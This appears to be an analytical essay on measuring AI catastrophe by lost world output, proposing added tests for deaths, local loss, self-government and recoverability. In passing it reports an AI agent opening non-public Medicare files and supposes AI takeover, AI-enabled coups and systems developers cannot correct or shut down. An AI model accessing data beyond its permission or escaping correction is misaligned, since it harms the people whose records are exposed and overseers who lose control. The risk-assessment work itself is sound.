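In 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public concern was about the agent's access to files it was not supposed to see, not about economic loss. Growth-adjusted loss for such an event is practically zero, which fairly describes its economic effect, and nobody would call the event a catastrophe. But a government whose records were open to any capable agent would have a serious problem, and adding up the tiny losses from many such events would not reveal it.

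*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead describes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very capable system causes a sudden disaster. Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total.

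She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms threatens human survival by itself. Then a cyber attack cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

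An analyst who measured each event separately would probably attribute nearly all of this loss to the blackout. But the transatlantic blackouts that Stix and colleagues priced would cost only 0.4% of five years' world output. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's story does much more damage because of the events that came before it.

Bales calls such a combination a "polycrisis", and his version has three parts. AI causes several distinct harms, their interaction makes the total much larger than the sum, and the total is large enough to be a catastrophe. He gives four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with the others:

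- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Responding to attacks can exhaust governments and hospitals, as Covid-19 did in Britain.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, and so have less reason to fix them.
- Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

In an invented example, each of ten AI harms would cost 0.3% of five years' world output if it happened alone, and each of the 45 pairs would add another 0.1% if both harms happened.

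| What the analyst measures | Loss | Class by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| One harm alone | 0.3% | Severe at most |
| The ten separate losses, added up | 3% | Unclear |
| One harm, given that the other nine happen | 1.2% | Unclear |
| All ten together | 7.5% | Catastrophic |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The third row follows the earlier advice to remove only the harm and keep everything else the same. But adding up ten such results gives 12%, because this counts every interaction twice. Bales warns about this kind of double counting. The total is right only if the analyst compares the actual world with one in which none of the ten harms occurred.

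Grouping harms requires someone to decide which ones belong together, and a determined analyst could push almost any total over a cut-off by adding more. Each harm removed from the baseline also makes it harder to estimate, because the baseline moves closer to the best achievable development of AI. A sensible rule would be to group harms only when the analyst can explain how one makes another worse, and to publish the total with and without the interactions.

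Neither paper estimates how strong the interactions are. Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyber attacks. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock in one region can spread everywhere, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies went on functioning. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so her account can't yet identify the point at which accumulated severe harms become existential.

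### Whether institutional decay reaches output in the end

An economist could reply that growth-adjusted loss does capture harm to institutions, but with a delay. Corrupt courts discourage investment, bad governments neglect schools, and a public that can't agree on facts makes expensive mistakes. If the decay lasts, output will fall below the baseline. On this view, the Delphi survey's separate levels for damage to democratic norms just record the same harm earlier.

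The reply is right about many ordinary cases. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies invest more, provide better schooling and health care, reform their economies more and have less unrest, although the evidence for these channels is weaker than for the overall gain. Even Kasirzadeh's story ends in an economic crash, and an honest measurement of the loss over 50 years would have included much of the damage.

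The effect on growth is hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline forecast. In the coup example, the country's growth falls by about 0.75 percentage points a year, which lowers world growth by about 0.2 points. A forecaster who expected the world to grow by 3% a year when the right figure was 2.8% would calculate a loss of almost 5% after 25 years, even if there had been no coup. The effect is about four times as large when measured in the country alone, but then the analyst depends on the new government's figures.

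AI could also weaken the connection between good government and output. Schools and hospitals raise output largely because educated, healthy people work better. If machines did most of the work, a government could neglect both and lose little production. Investment might not fall either, as long as the regime protected the owners of the machines. The evidence from 1960 to 2010 comes entirely from economies that needed human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. So a regime with an automated economy might never show the loss that the reply predicts.

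Even where the loss did appear, it would come too late to help reverse the coup. It might take 25 years to reach its full size, and economists might take even longer to agree that the coup had caused it. By then, the courts and elections that might have reversed the coup would have been gone for a generation.

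## Classifying a harm with loss and other tests together

Growth-adjusted loss needs other tests alongside it, because it can miss a coup or the destruction of a poor country. The procedure below is a new combination of tests from disaster economics, incident reporting and the philosophy of existential risk. Its cut-offs are matters of judgement, and it has no track record.

### The procedure

1. State the baseline and the horizon. The baseline is the economy with the same AI but without the harm, and the main horizon is five years. If the event is a deliberate choice about how fast to proceed with AI, report its cost and stop.
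2. Calculate the loss of world output under a slow and a fast baseline, and report both. A loss above 5% of five years' output is catastrophic, and one below 1% is severe at most. Between the two, look at how many countries the harm reached.
3. Count the deaths without putting a price on them. More than a million deaths make a harm catastrophic.
4. Measure the loss to the worst-hit population, fixing the area before doing the calculation. If at least a million people live there and the area loses more than half of its own output over five years, the harm is catastrophic.
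5. Estimate the chance that humanity can recover what it has lost, and give the evidence. If the harm has removed more than half of the expected value of humanity's future, it is existential.
6. Check whether people can still govern themselves and correct mistakes, for example by voting out a government or switching off an AI system. If a country has lost these abilities and the usual ways of regaining them no longer work, the harm is catastrophic. If all of humanity has lost them, repeat the previous step and count self-government as part of what people have lost.

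The harm belongs to the highest class that any test gives. Deaths, the loss to the worst-hit population and the loss of self-government can each raise a harm to catastrophic, and only the judgement about recovery can make it existential. No test can lower the class, so a depression keeps the class set by its economic loss even if it kills few people. The class should come down only when better evidence changes the result of a test, for instance if corrected records reduce a death count from 1.2 million to 700,000. For a harm that builds up slowly, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure every few years.

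Benefits from the same AI don't lower a harm's class either. A new cancer drug might be a reason to accept some risk of a pandemic, but it wouldn't make the pandemic smaller. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that release decisions should eventually take benefits into account, but that benefits are too diffuse to compare with harms at present. It is unclear, for example, how much extra GDP would balance the deaths from a terrorist attack.

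Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline case into too low a tier. For economic loss, this means preparing for the higher class when the range of estimates crosses a cut-off. If the estimated loss is 4% with slow growth and 7% with fast growth, the analyst should publish both figures and governments should plan for a catastrophe.

Without the condition about regaining self-government, the last test would classify every coup as a catastrophe. Acemoglu and colleagues counted 71 reversals of democracy between 1960 and 2010, or one every eight or nine months, and calling each of them a catastrophe would leave the word with little meaning. A coup is more dangerous when AI systems have replaced the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate could have ended it.

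### Five cases

The table applies the procedure to five cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Loss of world output over five years | Class by loss alone | What the other tests add | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression-sized disruption that recovers | about 9% | Catastrophic | Nothing | Catastrophic |
| Two-year pause in AI development | 11.3% | Catastrophic | It is a choice about pace | None |
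| Destroyed state of ten million poor people | 0.009% | Severe at most | Ten million deaths and the loss of all local output | Catastrophic |
| AI-enabled coup in a large economy that keeps growing | at most 0.5% | Severe at most | People cannot remove the new government | Catastrophic |
| AI takeover that kills everyone while output rises | about 0% | Severe at most | Humanity cannot recover | Existential |

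The pause is a false alarm. Its estimated loss depends on the assumption that growth returns to 10% afterwards but the economy never catches up with its old path. The destroyed state, the coup and the takeover are misses, which are more serious errors because anyone relying on loss alone would give these events no more attention than a regional blackout. These cases come from attempts to find the measure's weak points, so one correct answer in five doesn't show how often it would fail on ordinary harms. A bank theft or a brief power cut would be classified as severe at most, with or without the extra tests.

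Some of these classifications are more secure than others. The destroyed state would remain catastrophic even if the threshold for deaths were 10% of humanity, or if everyone escaped alive, because the local loss is enough by itself. The coup's classification depends entirely on the test of self-government, which requires more judgement than a death count. The pause's classification depends on the decision made before any calculation, which a government could abuse by describing a ruinous policy as a pause. An analyst should therefore look for a date or condition for resuming development, and report any deaths caused by the delay along with the economic cost.

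### What several scales can miss

Other designs already rate several kinds of harm separately. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker applies this taxonomy to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit cases to. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*.

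The tracker rates one incident at a time and, according to its own description, misses diffuse harms such as worker displacement. Growth-adjusted loss might also miss these, and so could the procedure's local test if the workers lived in many different places. In that case, the analyst should also report the loss with equity weights.

Intangible harms, which nobody can see directly, are also harder to rate. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which describes the framework behind most of the tracker's categories, notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm. A language model does the tracker's ratings. Its makers report that it agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they have not yet published the supporting article.

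Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried out an earlier version of the scale, with ten categories, as part of a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An analyst works through eight criteria in order, including whether AI was a cause, how bad the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. A rating of severe or catastrophic in any one category is enough to escalate the incident. They rejected economic impact as a separate criterion because it would exclude harms that aren't financial, but kept financial loss as one of the ten categories.

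The framework led to escalation for five of the ten incidents it was applied to, a lesser alert for two and no action for three. The scale worked badly for psychological harm and manipulation. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak, including some of children. Another case concerned roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, although that figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot had harmed.

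Neither case reached the severe level in any category. Both scored one level lower in several categories, but the framework could not combine those scores or give extra weight to child victims. It escalated both cases only because the harm crossed borders. The tracker's current version adds categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation, which should fix part of the problem.

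Loss of control needs a different approach, because waiting for measurable damage could be fatal. Gomez and colleagues find that definitions of loss of control are still immature, but they would escalate an incident immediately, without relying on the severity scale, if the developer can't confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down. They would do the same if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if someone has stolen a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. Similarly, a takeover can meet the test of self-government before output falls or anyone dies.

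To catch harms that build up over many incidents, Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a cause and occur within 30 to 90 days of each other. They concede that this can fail. Investigators linked the incidents in a Russian disinformation campaign only months or years after they occurred. A window of 30 to 90 days is also much too short for the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe.

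Caputo and colleagues recommend defining tiers with numbers where analysts can estimate them and with scenarios where they can't. They think damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights may be inherently hard to quantify. For such risks, a fully realised harmful scenario would define the highest tier, and partial versions the lower ones. For self-government, a severe case might be a rigged election that the courts later overturn. A national government that citizens can no longer remove would be catastrophic, and a permanent world dictatorship would be existential.

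Their tiers rank AI systems by expected harm, so an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one could both be acceptable. The classes used here have a different purpose and leave probability out.

### Objections

A critic could say that using several scales hides arbitrary weights rather than removing them. The AI Incident Database's overall severity scale uses "severe" for both a small number of deaths and a significant disruption of civil liberties across a whole nation, so a fatal car crash can get the same rating as that disruption. For the later scale with separate categories, the database's *Scalable AI incident classification* explicitly avoids treating the same level in different categories as equivalent. But if a given level leads to the same response in every category, the levels are equivalent in practice.

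The cut-offs in the procedure have the same problem. A million deaths or a loss of $28 trillion, which is 5% of five years' world output, makes a harm catastrophic. Dividing the loss by the deaths gives $28 million per death, nearly three times the value that American agencies use. With a threshold of 800 million deaths, the figure would be $35,000. No choice of cut-offs is neutral, but anyone can calculate what these imply and propose different ones. A single total in dollars also contains weights, which are harder to see because they are built into the price put on a life.

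Taking the highest class that any test gives can also overstate a harm. Suppose each test wrongly raises the class of 5% of harms, and the errors are independent. With the four tests added to loss, about 19% of harms would be classed too high. With 13 categories, about 49% would be. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower both figures, but the calculation is a good reason to use few tests and set demanding thresholds. The analyst should also name the test that raised the class. An independent panel should reach the same result before a government uses the word "catastrophic" to justify emergency powers.

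The rule's strictness can cause misses as well as false alarms. The deepfake case scored moderately high in several categories but not high enough in any one. Adding the scores would have caught it, but the result would then depend much more on the weights. A better solution is to group related incidents before rating them, so that the analyst assesses the harm to thousands of victims together.

The judgement that a harm is permanent is the hardest part to defend, because nobody can audit a prediction about the next thousand years. Analysts can, however, audit the evidence for it. Gomez and colleagues break the problem into four parts:

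- whether anyone can stop the process that is causing harm
- whether the people responsible can regain control of the system
- whether they can restore its data and software
- whether society can recover, including its institutions and public trust

For each part, the analyst estimates *D*, the share of the damage that people cannot undo, from 0 to 1. It may take hours to find out whether someone can stop the process, but years to learn whether society will recover. The analyst therefore starts with the highest *D* that the early evidence allows and revises it later. This reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when consequences are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the option to change course after learning more.

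This approach needs to change before it can help classify existential harms. Starting from the worst case makes sense for requesting international help, because an unnecessary request does relatively little harm. But the worst case for almost any large war includes permanent collapse, so the same rule would classify nearly every such war as existential. The class should depend on the best estimate, with the worst case reported next to it.

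Gomez and colleagues also assume that if people can't regain control of a system, all the later damage is irreversible, which isn't always true. Someone who releases a computer worm may lose control of it for good, yet users can still repair their machines and carry on. The analyst should therefore assess society's recovery separately, even when no one can regain control of the system.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which repairs are feasible is partly political, and that a rich country may judge a recovery possible when a poor one would not. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether a harm is permanent, even with the same evidence. Publishing the estimated chance of recovery shows the disagreement but can't settle it.

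### When loss alone is enough

Loss alone is good enough when the decision concerns money, as it does in insurance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise in which a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and the losses come from property damage, interrupted business and claims for injured workers. An insurer needs to know how much it would pay and how likely the event is, not whether the event is catastrophic or existential.

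In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues use, the total loss over a period is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

where *n* is the random number of events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If the number of events doesn't affect their size, the average total is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss. An event that occurs once in 50 years and costs $100 billion therefore has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An insurer would charge more than its share of that, because it has to survive the year in which the event happens.

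Carpenter and colleagues say the main difficulty with AI is that nobody has thought of some of the possible events yet. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Adding a death count or a test of permanence wouldn't help identify events nobody has thought of. But insurers do need their own loss figure, because policies cover damaged property as well as some lost output, and a share of world output is of little use for setting a premium.

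Legislators can also set a liability cap, which limits how much a company has to pay after an accident, without deciding which class the accident belongs to. The cap can be a sum of money, or a share of output so that it keeps pace with growth. But legislators shouldn't use lost output to divide the compensation among victims, because the families of poor victims would receive less. A cap is also irrelevant to extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation.

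For incident reporting, a loss threshold works well when the damage is financial and appears quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Under its rules, the thresholds for classifying a failure of a critical service as major include a cost above €100,000, the number of customers affected and the length of the failure. A bank can estimate these figures soon after a failure. But the theft of a dangerous AI model might cost nothing for months before someone uses the model in an attack, so regulators should require a report of the theft itself.
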